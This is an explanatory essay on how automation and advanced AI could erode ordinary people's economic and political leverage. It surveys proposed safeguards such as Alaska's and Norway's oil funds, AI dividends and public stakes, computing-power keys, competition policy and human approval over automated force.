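Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine warned in 2025 of an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse that leaves many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. They argue that governments build schools, and companies pay good salaries, partly because educated people bring in taxes and profits. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would lose that reason to invest in its people. They think the effect could be stronger than with oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and because oil runs out.

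The same year, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because companies and governments that replace people with AI outcompete those that do not. This can happen without anyone planning to seize power. Co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, discussed the idea with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He put the chance of humanity losing much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, although he thought the most likely path also included a failure to control the AI systems.

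Carvalho examines an extreme case in which robots are so capable that their owners need no workers and could live apart from everyone else. Even a harsh feudal lord, he points out, needed peasants to grow his food, a steward to manage his estate, and a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith. Carvalho thinks the robot owners might abolish public schools, pensions and health care, and might even see no reason for other people to exist.

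Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a shorter version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In his view, democracy rests on the idea that the economy needs the whole population. Without that leverage, he wrote, "the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working". He also noted that John D. Rockefeller, the richest American of the Gilded Age, had a fortune of about 2 per cent of the country's GDP, which would be about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion. Amodei has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be very powerful, but Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, has similar fears.

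The writers disagree about who would end up in control.

| Version | Who would still have power | How likely the writers think it is |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | A wealthy elite | More likely than not, over the coming centuries |
| Drago and Laine | Governments and companies that live on income from AI | The default, unless strong institutions or continued reliance on human work prevent it |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Perhaps no human at all | A substantial risk |
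| Carvalho | A small elite living apart | A tail risk, meaning unlikely but extreme |
| Amodei | A few very rich people, or governments with automated forces | A serious risk that may already be starting |

### Being needed is not enough

The first premise is wrong as stated. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", but cotton planters needed their slaves, Southern mines and railways needed the convicts they leased, and both groups were treated brutally. People also don't always lose their rights when employers stop needing them. Most pensioners no longer work but still have their rights, and black Southerners gained the vote while machines were taking over the cotton harvest.

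A more accurate premise is that people can defend their rights when they can withhold something that elites want and can neither replace cheaply nor seize. Planters could seize a slave's labour, and the managers at Homestead could replace the strikers, but General Motors could do neither at Flint. Pensioners can withhold their votes from a government that cuts their pensions.

| What people can withhold | How elites have got round this | What AI might add |
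|---|---|---|
| Labour | Force, or replacement workers | A cheap substitute for most workers |
| Taxes | Oil income | Income from AI companies |
| Armed service | Hired guards, small professional armies | Drones and robots |
| Votes | Fraud, intimidation, literacy tests | Cheaper persuasion |
| Peace and order | Repression, or promises they can break | Earlier detection of organisers |

The right to vote depends on other people upholding it. Southern states took the vote from almost all black men after 1890, and neither Congress nor the Supreme Court stopped them. A pensioner's vote is valuable to her because politicians need to win elections and because officials, judges and soldiers would not let them ignore the result.

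Machines could make most labour cheap to replace, but people might still have votes, allies or the ability to cause disorder. Under the revised premise, their rights would collapse only if AI weakened those as well.

### How much work AI had replaced by late 2026

At the end of 2026, employers still depended on most people's work. In 2025 Amodei had predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He stood by this in January 2026, but agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that by the middle of the year AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he saw a "decent possibility" of large and lasting job losses. In November, *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) still treated a major AI shock to employment as something that might happen.

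Forecasts differ mainly over whether displaced workers will find other jobs. About 250 years ago, 90 per cent of Americans lived on farms. Machines eventually took over most of the farm work, and people moved to factories and then offices. Amodei doubts that this will happen again because AI can learn so many kinds of mental work at once, including the new jobs that displaced workers might move into. Developers also often fix a model's weaknesses within months. In 2023, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages without causing mass unemployment, but Carvalho thinks AI could advance faster and further than they assumed.

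Some economists reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle does not guarantee a living wage. If an AI system could draft a contract for 2p, no employer would pay a person more than 2p for the same draft, and checking her work might cost more than that, in which case she would be redundant.

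### Bargaining power under partial automation

As long as some tasks still need people, automation can make those who do them more powerful. Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people, who each produce goods worth £100 a day. If machines take over nine tenths of the work and output stays the same, 100 people remain, and each can stop the production of goods worth £1,000 a day by striking. Strikers in a few General Motors plants had similar power over the whole company.

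But the 900 people who lost their jobs are now potential strikebreakers. The remaining workers keep their advantage only if their skills are hard to learn or, as at Flint, they can keep replacements out. An employer facing a strike may also automate sooner, as planters did in the Mississippi Delta in 1965. Partial automation could therefore strengthen some workers while weakening many more, though all of them would still earn taxable wages and be able to vote.

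People may not use their votes to defend everyone's rights. According to Jacobs, earlier automation tended to increase support for right-wing populist parties even where displaced workers could claim welfare. He links this to hostility towards outsiders and nostalgia for authoritarian rule, and suggests that people miss the status and purpose of a job as well as the pay. In his survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, one worker in five said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their pay.

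People in the survey who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system was rigged. The increase was steepest among those who valued work for its purpose, company or status. The survey cannot prove that fear of AI caused the distrust, but it suggests that governments could replace lost wages and still face angry voters, some of whom might support leaders who want to take rights away from others.

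Full automation would eliminate the bargaining power that workers get from their labour. A strike would not halt any work, and no group of workers would have a skill that employers could not get elsewhere.

### Customers, taxes and soldiers

Owners of fully automated companies might still want customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy that depends on mass production. If AI eliminates skilled jobs, fewer people can afford mass-produced goods, and the owners of the technology may suffer too.

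This would give owners a reason to protect other people's incomes only if someone else paid for them. Suppose the owners as a group paid £100 in tax so that people without work could buy £100 of their products. The owners would get their £100 back but lose the £60 it cost to make the products. A single company would gain from customers whose incomes other owners paid for, so companies might favour public payments while each tried to avoid the tax.

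Governments would also lose income tax just as more people needed support. Carvalho expects them to turn to taxes on companies and capital, which would give AI companies a say in what the state pays for. Countries outside the United States might struggle to collect these taxes, since American companies could move their profits to tax havens. He imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today the family pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it would sell nothing and employ nobody, so none of those taxes would apply. A government could still tax the factory and the land, which are hard to hide, if it could make the family pay.

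The experience of oil states suggests that such an income helps dictatorships survive, but gives less reason to expect established democracies to fall.

Garfinkel's argument also implies that democracy would cost the rich more in an automated economy. In the earlier example of 10 rich and 90 poor people, voters set a tax of 20 per cent, which left each poor person with £6 a year and cost each rich person £9. Suppose automation moved the society's whole £1,000 income to the rich, giving them £100 each. Voters would then need a tax of 60 per cent to provide everyone else with £6, which would cost each rich person £54.

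If automation also made the economy ten times larger, a 6 per cent tax would be enough. It would still cost each rich person £54, but out of an income of £1,000. Fast growth would make it much easier for the rich to be generous, although voters might want more than £6.

The end of conscription in many countries provides a partial test of this argument. The United States ended the draft in 1973 and France ended conscription in 2001, and neither took away anyone's vote as a result. But both countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, so these cases do not show what would happen if citizens lost every form of leverage at once.

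### Force that needs fewer people

In the past, coercion needed human guards, soldiers and officials. Slaveholders relied on patrols, and the owners at Homestead on the National Guard. These people could refuse, as some American militiamen and the Romanian army did.

Amodei argues that this dependence limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because people are often unwilling to carry out the cruellest orders. A ruler with a large force of autonomous drones would not face that limit. AI could also read huge numbers of private messages and identify disloyal groups before they could organise. In his later essay, Amodei adds that trained soldiers are more likely than drones to object to an unlawful order.

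Human soldiers have often obeyed such orders too, as they did at Iquique and in Tiananmen Square. Their ability to refuse is an unreliable safeguard, but it has sometimes decided whether a government survived, and automation would remove it. The change might come in stages. As long as drones need technicians and commanders, those people can still refuse, though a ruler would find it easier to recruit a few hundred loyal people than a loyal army.

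Some evidence suggests that AI already helps governments control unrest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems after protests, and that these purchases helped to suppress unrest. China has also exported the technology to many countries, especially autocracies and weak democracies. These systems make repression easier by helping the police find people, but governments still need police to make the arrests.

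Governments might also face more unrest. Duvenaud told Wiblin that states can tolerate today's level of protest because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no work and AI helped them to organise, he thinks governments would feel forced to restrict protest. They would also have less reason to let people move freely, since the economy would no longer need them to get to work. He adds that people who all depend on a fixed public budget may become less willing to let rivals speak and organise, because any gain for one group would be a loss for another. He acknowledges that this problem would shrink if people could persuade the government to increase the budget.

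On this account, people would lose rights because they had become more active, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they would have no power. Historically, unrest can lead to either reform or repression. The Swing riots helped to frighten the British Parliament into reform, but the labourers who rioted were punished and did not get the vote. Whether unrest wins concessions depends heavily on the cost of repression, which AI could reduce.

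Leaders might not need to repress voters they could persuade. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority support but are unsure what policies they will want later. A divided public helps them because they can win a new majority by changing a few minds. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, they have more reason to divide the public. Competition between two elites can instead discourage division, since a rival can also win over a divided public easily. People would keep the vote in this model, but it would be a weaker check on the elites who shaped their opinions.

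### Law, property and divided elites

One objection is that people in democracies already have the vote and will not give it up just because they have lost their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could direct support to people who lose work to automation. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory partly supports this objection, since they expect people to keep the vote after the threat of revolution that won it has passed.

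Rich democracies have also been very stable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Since then, elected leaders in some richer countries, including Hungary, have weakened courts and independent media without abolishing elections. Most of these stable democracies were also rich because their people worked. If wealth protects democracy by giving a country a large, educated and well-paid workforce, it may stop doing so when machines produce the wealth, but it could continue if it works by giving people more to lose from political conflict.

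Property rights might also protect people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems own nothing, all income will go to the people who own them. Leaders of governments and AI companies would also have strong reasons to keep control, and could ask AI systems to warn them if they were losing it. This is a strong objection to the idea that all humans would lose power, at least if the systems do what their owners want. It offers much less reassurance to people who own little, and the essay accepts that very few people could end up holding power.

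Duvenaud doubts that even owners would be safe. He told Wiblin that English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits he cannot show that human owners would suffer the same fate. The aristocrats lost ground to other people rather than to machines, and many of them stayed rich for generations. The Native Americans of the cotton belt are a more worrying precedent, because the government that could have enforced their legal title wanted them gone.

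Wide ownership of AI would help with part of the problem. Carvalho considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run, which seemed more likely to him after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model in January 2025. Small organisations and individuals could then run their own systems, and no company could threaten to cut them off. He warns that a few companies might dominate the most profitable uses of AI, and that governments might restrict access for security reasons. Cheap AI would not restore demand for human labour either, and someone with a capable AI system but no land, energy or money might have little to sell.

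Elites might also protect other people's rights because they believe in them. British voters and politicians ended slavery in the colonies at considerable expense, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Carvalho is pessimistic because he expects automation to separate the rich from everyone else, which would weaken their sympathy for other people and any shared national identity. That is speculative, and distance can also help people oppose injustice. Most British opponents of slavery had never met a slave, and many were better able to condemn slavery because they did not depend on it.

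Rivalry within the elite may protect political rights more dependably than goodwill. British Liberals extended the vote to people they expected to support them, and neither party needed those people's labour to gain from their votes. This incentive could survive full automation as long as rivals settled their disputes through elections. A group that could win by force with its own drones and robots would have less reason to seek popular support.

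People may also act before they lose their leverage. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He says their account includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that restrains it. He argues that people act on their expectations, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden social upheaval that begins because people believe very advanced AI is coming. This upheaval could start before the AI arrives.

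*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly suggests that people could deal with problems as they appear, with help from AI. Duvenaud replies that competition between countries would leave governments unable to slow automation even if voters demanded it. Both sides leave the outcome open, but workers would have more power if they organised while employers still needed them, because they could strike as well as vote for lasting protections. If they waited until machines could do their jobs and police their protests, they would have to rely on their votes, which others might no longer feel obliged to count.

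### Losing a reason to use force

Automation might make one kind of abuse, coerced labour, less common. Planters, lords and mine owners used force because they wanted people's work. An owner with capable machines would have no economic reason to enslave anyone, jail a worker for quitting or hold a migrant's passport.

This would benefit people who had something to live on. But elites have also used force to take land from people whose work they did not want, and machines need land and energy too. Duvenaud told Wiblin that life might be comfortable for a long time, with cheap goods and services for nearly everyone. He expects the danger to come later, if the machine economy grows until it runs short of some basic resource. A family living on an acre would then be using land and energy that others wanted for something else.

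## Protections that do not depend on being needed as workers

A family's legal title to its acre protects them only if somebody with power will enforce it. The same is true of most of the protections that writers on AI propose in place of bargaining power at work. Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that people should worry about how long any arrangement will last if it leaves them without power, even if it keeps them comfortable. The table compares the main proposals on that basis.

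| Proposal | What people would hold | Who could take it away | Main cost of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | A legal claim to a regular income | A majority in the legislature | Lost votes |
| A public fund | A say, as voters, in how the state uses the returns | The government or legislature | Lost votes, and sometimes the need to amend the constitution |
| Individual capital accounts | Shares in their own names | The state, or managers who dilute the shares | Compensation, if courts insist on it |
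| Personal rights to computing power | A key that switches on part of a data centre | The state, or whoever controls the chips | Idle machines until someone replaces them |
| Competition and wide access to AI | A choice of suppliers, or a system of their own | Dominant companies, if regulators let them | Legal penalties |
| Human checks on automated force | The chance that an official will refuse an order | Whoever appoints the officials and controls the software | Conflict with courts, legislators and the officials |

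### Cash payments and Alaska's dividend

The most familiar proposal is a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Carvalho thinks elites who no longer needed other people would have no incentive to support one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest taxing AI services and returning money to people as rebates, but they warn that a later government could withhold the rebates.

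Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly all its residents since 1982. In 1976, while workers were still building the state's oil pipeline, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of oil and mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The first deposit was $734,000. By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), or about $150,000 for each person who receives the dividend.

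Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but does not mention the dividend, which comes from an ordinary law that sets a formula for the amount. The state followed the formula for more than 30 years. When officials asked voters in 1999 whether to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, more than 80 per cent said no. Then oil prices collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, cutting it from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not oblige the state to pay, because the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it.

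Since then the legislature has set the amount through the yearly budget. In 2026 it chose to pay nearly 600,000 people $1,000 each, plus $200 towards energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, calculates that the formula would have paid about $3,900 each, or $1.8 billion more in total. He campaigns for larger dividends, but the formula is still law.

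The money did not go to a small elite. Alaska's Permanent Fund now provides about two thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, and the state has had no personal income tax since 1980, so the dividend competes for money with schools and police. But cutting the dividend takes the same amount from a poor family as from a rich one. Legislators may not spend the fund's principal, but they can let inflation erode it. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026, and for the second year running none of it went to protect the principal from inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026).

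Alaska's voters have prevented the abolition of the dividend but not a cut of about two thirds. Most of them also have jobs, so the dividend's survival is weak evidence of how a payment would fare if its recipients had no leverage besides their votes.

### Norway's fund and plans for an AI fund

Norway's government spends part of its oil fund through the national budget, on such things as pensions and hospitals, and pays citizens no dividend from it. Parliament created the fund in 1990, and it received its first money in 1996. By late 2025 it held more than 20 trillion kroner, about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Since 2001 governments have aimed to spend no more over time than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they now put at 3 per cent a year.

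That limit is a political agreement, and parliament can vote to spend more, as it did during the pandemic in 2020. The agreement has lasted because the main parties support it and voters can punish a government that breaks it. Without elections, a ruler could use the fund as they wished, even if its rules were the same.

Several American politicians want a similar fund for AI. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would require leading AI companies to give half their shares to a public fund, which would pay dividends and help to finance housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports an estimate that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would initially pay out 5 per cent a year, or about $1,000 a person. A seven-member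 commission would oversee the fund, and the government would get voting rights in the companies and seats on their boards.

The companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Legal protections for property could therefore stop the public from acquiring the shares, even though the same protections would defend those shares once the public owned them.

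President Donald Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. In July OpenAI was in early talks to give the government 5 per cent of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the aim is to share the gains from AI. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggest he may also want government goodwill or contracts. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2 per cent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. Shared among all Americans, that would be a single payment of about $175 each.

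According to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*, officials have also considered putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A child would own the shares in her account, whereas a later Congress could redirect the dividends from Sanders's fund with an ordinary law, much as Alaska's legislature has done.

None of these plans had become law by late August 2026, and the administration had given no details of its own. James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, campaigned for an "AI dividend", as Knight (2026) reports in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). The British government launched a £500 million AI fund that year, but it is meant to support domestic start-ups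 and reduce dependence on foreign AI.

A government that owns part of an AI company gains when the company grows, so it may regulate the company more leniently. The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* objects that public shareholding could protect established companies from competitors and discourage innovation. Norway faced a similar problem in November 2025, when its parliament suspended the ethical exclusions of its sovereign wealth fund pending a review. The government had warned that the exclusions might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest technology companies.

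*An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) argues that a tax is the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI. A tax would avoid a fight over who sits on company boards. But it would be easier to repeal than a shareholding, and the state would still want the companies to make large profits.

### A payment compared with a share

Suppose a country has 10 million adults. Under one plan, the state taxes AI companies and pays each adult £5,000 a year, £50 billion in total. Under another, each adult owns £100,000 of AI shares that pay a 5 per cent dividend, also £5,000 a year. A new government then wants to take the money.

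| What the government does | Left to an adult with the payment | Left to an adult with the shares | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeals the payment | Nothing | £5,000 a year | Lost votes |
| Taxes either income at 80 per cent | £1,000 a year | £1,000 a year | Lost votes |
| Takes the shares, and courts enforce full compensation | £5,000 a year | £100,000 in cash | £1 trillion |
| Takes the shares and ignores the courts | £5,000 a year | Nothing | Whatever force it needs |

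Taking the shares lawfully would cost the government as much as 20 years of payments, so it would gain nothing. But if ministers thought there was only a one in ten chance that anyone could make them pay, the expected cost of taking shares worth £1 trillion would fall to £100 billion. Ownership is safer than a payment only as long as courts rule against the government and officials obey the courts. Even then, legislators could use a simple vote to pass a heavy tax that took most of the income.

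Britain's Child Trust Fund shows the advantage of ownership. The government put at least £250 into an account for almost every child born from September 2002. A new government ended the scheme for children born from January 2011, but those who already had accounts kept them.

Private savings are a weak protection if a government can pressure people into handing them over, as Hungary's did in late 2010. It told about three million members of private pension funds that they would lose future state pension rights unless they moved their savings to the state. Nearly all of them moved, and the state gained assets worth about a tenth of the country's yearly income. The governing party had a two-thirds majority in parliament and had just restricted the constitutional court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

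People can also lose shares by selling them. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group controlled much of the country's industry. When the US Congress settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave Native people shares in new corporations and barred them from selling those shares for 20 years. It later extended the ban unless shareholders voted to lift it. Such a ban prevents people from losing their shares in a bad year, but it also stops them from selling shares when they need money.

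### A treaty right and the force behind it

Native tribes in western Washington had a right that did not depend on employers needing their labour. In treaties of 1854 and 1855, they gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" settlers. State officials restricted their fishing for decades, and by the early 1970s the tribes were catching only about 5 per cent of the salmon. Officers arrested Billy Frank Jr., a Nisqually fisherman, more than 50 times.

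In September 1970 police used tear gas against a fishing camp on the Puyallup River, and the federal government sued the state on the tribes' behalf. Judge George Boldt ruled in 1974 that the treaties entitled the tribes to up to half of the fish that people could catch without depleting the stock. Many non-tribal fishermen defied the ruling, and the state's supreme court held that state agencies could not carry it out. Boldt took over management of the fishery, and federal officers patrolled it. The US Supreme Court largely upheld his ruling in 1979, and the tribes' share of the catch rose to about half in the following years.

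The tribes won although they were a small minority of voters, which makes this a hopeful case for people whose work nobody needs. Because the right was written down, protesters could claim it in court more than a century later. But several generations lost most of their catch in the meantime, and the tribes needed the federal government to make the state obey, as black voters had during Reconstruction. Congress could also have ended the right, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1903 that it may break a treaty with a tribe by passing a law.

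### Computing power that citizens could withhold

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to distribute power as well as money. They suggest that a state could give each citizen a key to a portion of its computing power. Only that citizen could activate this portion or lease it to someone else. They compare this to workers' ability to withhold their labour.

Suppose the keys controlled 40 per cent of a country's AI chips. If half the holders refused to lease theirs, a fifth of the country's AI computing power would stop. Neither a cash payment nor an ordinary share gives people a comparable threat. But one person's refusal would make no difference, so holders would need an organisation like a union, and poor holders might be unable to go without the rent for long.

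Companies could break such a strike by using data centres abroad or building new ones without keys. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so the right would have to cover each new generation of machines. The state that issued the keys could cancel them or send police to the data centre.

Computing power is in one respect easier to seize than labour, because a chip works just as well after it is stolen, whereas slaveholders and lords got little careful work by force. The keys would therefore help citizens against companies if the government enforced their rights to the keys, but would help little against the government itself.

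### Competition and wider access

Competition policy would give people a choice of AI suppliers, so that no single company could cut them off. Carvalho wants regulators to block concentrations of power even when prices stay low, which he says was the original purpose of American competition law in 1890. He gives the example of an investor who buys 51 per cent of a $100 billion company. That company buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 per cent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion in total but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits. A regulator that looked only at market shares within each industry could miss this.

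Competition limits owners' power more than their wealth. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, and its founder, John D. Rockefeller, became richer as shares in the new companies rose. Carvalho also warns that poorly designed rules could slow innovation. He expects AI companies to lobby hard against the policy, so citizens might need help from a rival part of the elite.

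He would also fill some seats in the legislature by lot, as ancient Athens did for its council, so that ordinary people could defend their own interests. Members chosen this way would have less expertise and be less accountable to voters. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies chosen largely by lot to advise on constitutional questions, including abortion, but elected politicians and voters made the decisions. Members who only give advice would have little power against a united elite.

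Drago and Laine want developers to concentrate on technology that keeps people economically useful and prevents anyone from monopolising advanced AI. If this succeeded, workers would keep some bargaining power for longer, but success depends on people with AI doing better work than AI alone.

Carvalho advises countries outside the United States to build their own AI systems, partly so that American companies cannot threaten to cut them off. That would protect a government's independence, but its citizens would gain only if they could control their government.

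### Human checks on automated force

Courts can protect shares, treaties and votes only if the police and army obey the courts. Hendrycks and colleagues want explicit human approval for severe or escalatory military attacks, but consider approval of every minor engagement less important. They warn that officers can end up clicking "accept" by reflex because the machines work too fast to follow.

Their main concern is an accidental war. Minor uses of force may matter more for citizens' rights, because a government can suppress opposition through thousands of individual arrests without ordering anything that looks like an attack. A check on repression would therefore have to cover police drones and surveillance as well as missiles.

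Existing checks are easy to change. Since 2012 US Defense Department policy has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department's leaders can rewrite that policy. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Public opinion worked as a check there because the supervisors had to face voters.

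A leader can also replace an official who refuses. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still caused a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August. A law on automated forces could make refusal more effective by requiring approval from people the leader cannot dismiss, and by having that requirement built into the machines. Someone would still have to inspect the software and stop a government that secretly removed the requirement.

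### Acting while workers still have leverage

The case for acting early follows the logic of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote, in which people use temporary power to win something that outlasts it. Suppose a general strike would cost owners £100 billion today but only £10 billion once machines do most of the work. Workers could use the threat of a strike to win a large settlement today, but not to defend it later. They would therefore do better to ask for things that are hard to reverse, such as shares in their own names or legal limits on automated policing, than for a payment that depends on a yearly vote.

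Carvalho adds that nobody yet knows who will gain most from AI, so people may still agree to share the gains, and the groups that would resist are not yet fully organised. Alaska and Norway both set up their funds before most of the money arrived, which gives this some support. But neither needed strikes to do so, and workers in different industries might not agree on what to demand.

Acting early is also expensive. Paying $12,000 a year to about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion, more than half of what the federal government collected in 2025. A fund yielding 5 per cent a year would need to hold about $62 trillion to provide the same income. A government could raise such sums much more easily if AI made the economy several times larger, but it cannot spend that growth before it happens.

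Taking a half stake in the AI companies could also slow the growth that is meant to pay for everything else, because investors might expect a second levy and build less. Sanders's bill would take the shares only once, and a levy on past investment does not by itself make new investment less profitable. But the government would have to convince investors that it would not take more, and they could find its promise as hard to trust as citizens would find promises from AI's owners.

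Early rules may also be bad ones. Alaska's first dividend law would have paid people $50 for each year they had lived in the state since 1959, so newcomers would have received far less than long-standing residents. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. Making a rule hard for elites to repeal also makes its mistakes hard to correct. If a country wrote today's ideas about AI into its constitution, it might end up with a stake in the wrong companies or rights to an obsolete type of chip.

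Others doubt the need to hurry. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market from AI as of July 2026. This is a reason not to start large payments immediately, but a weaker reason not to prepare for them, because AI capabilities are improving quickly.

One compromise is to agree now on rules that take effect only if AI profits become enormous. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. Companies might sign because the promise costs them little unless they become extremely profitable. However, a company that did would have a strong reason to escape the contract and the money to fight it in court.

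OpenAI has already revised a promise of this kind. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above the limit going to the charity that controlled the company. In October 2025 it removed the limits and gave the charity a stake of about 26 per cent instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change in court, but they accepted it in return for commitments on safety and on the charity's control.
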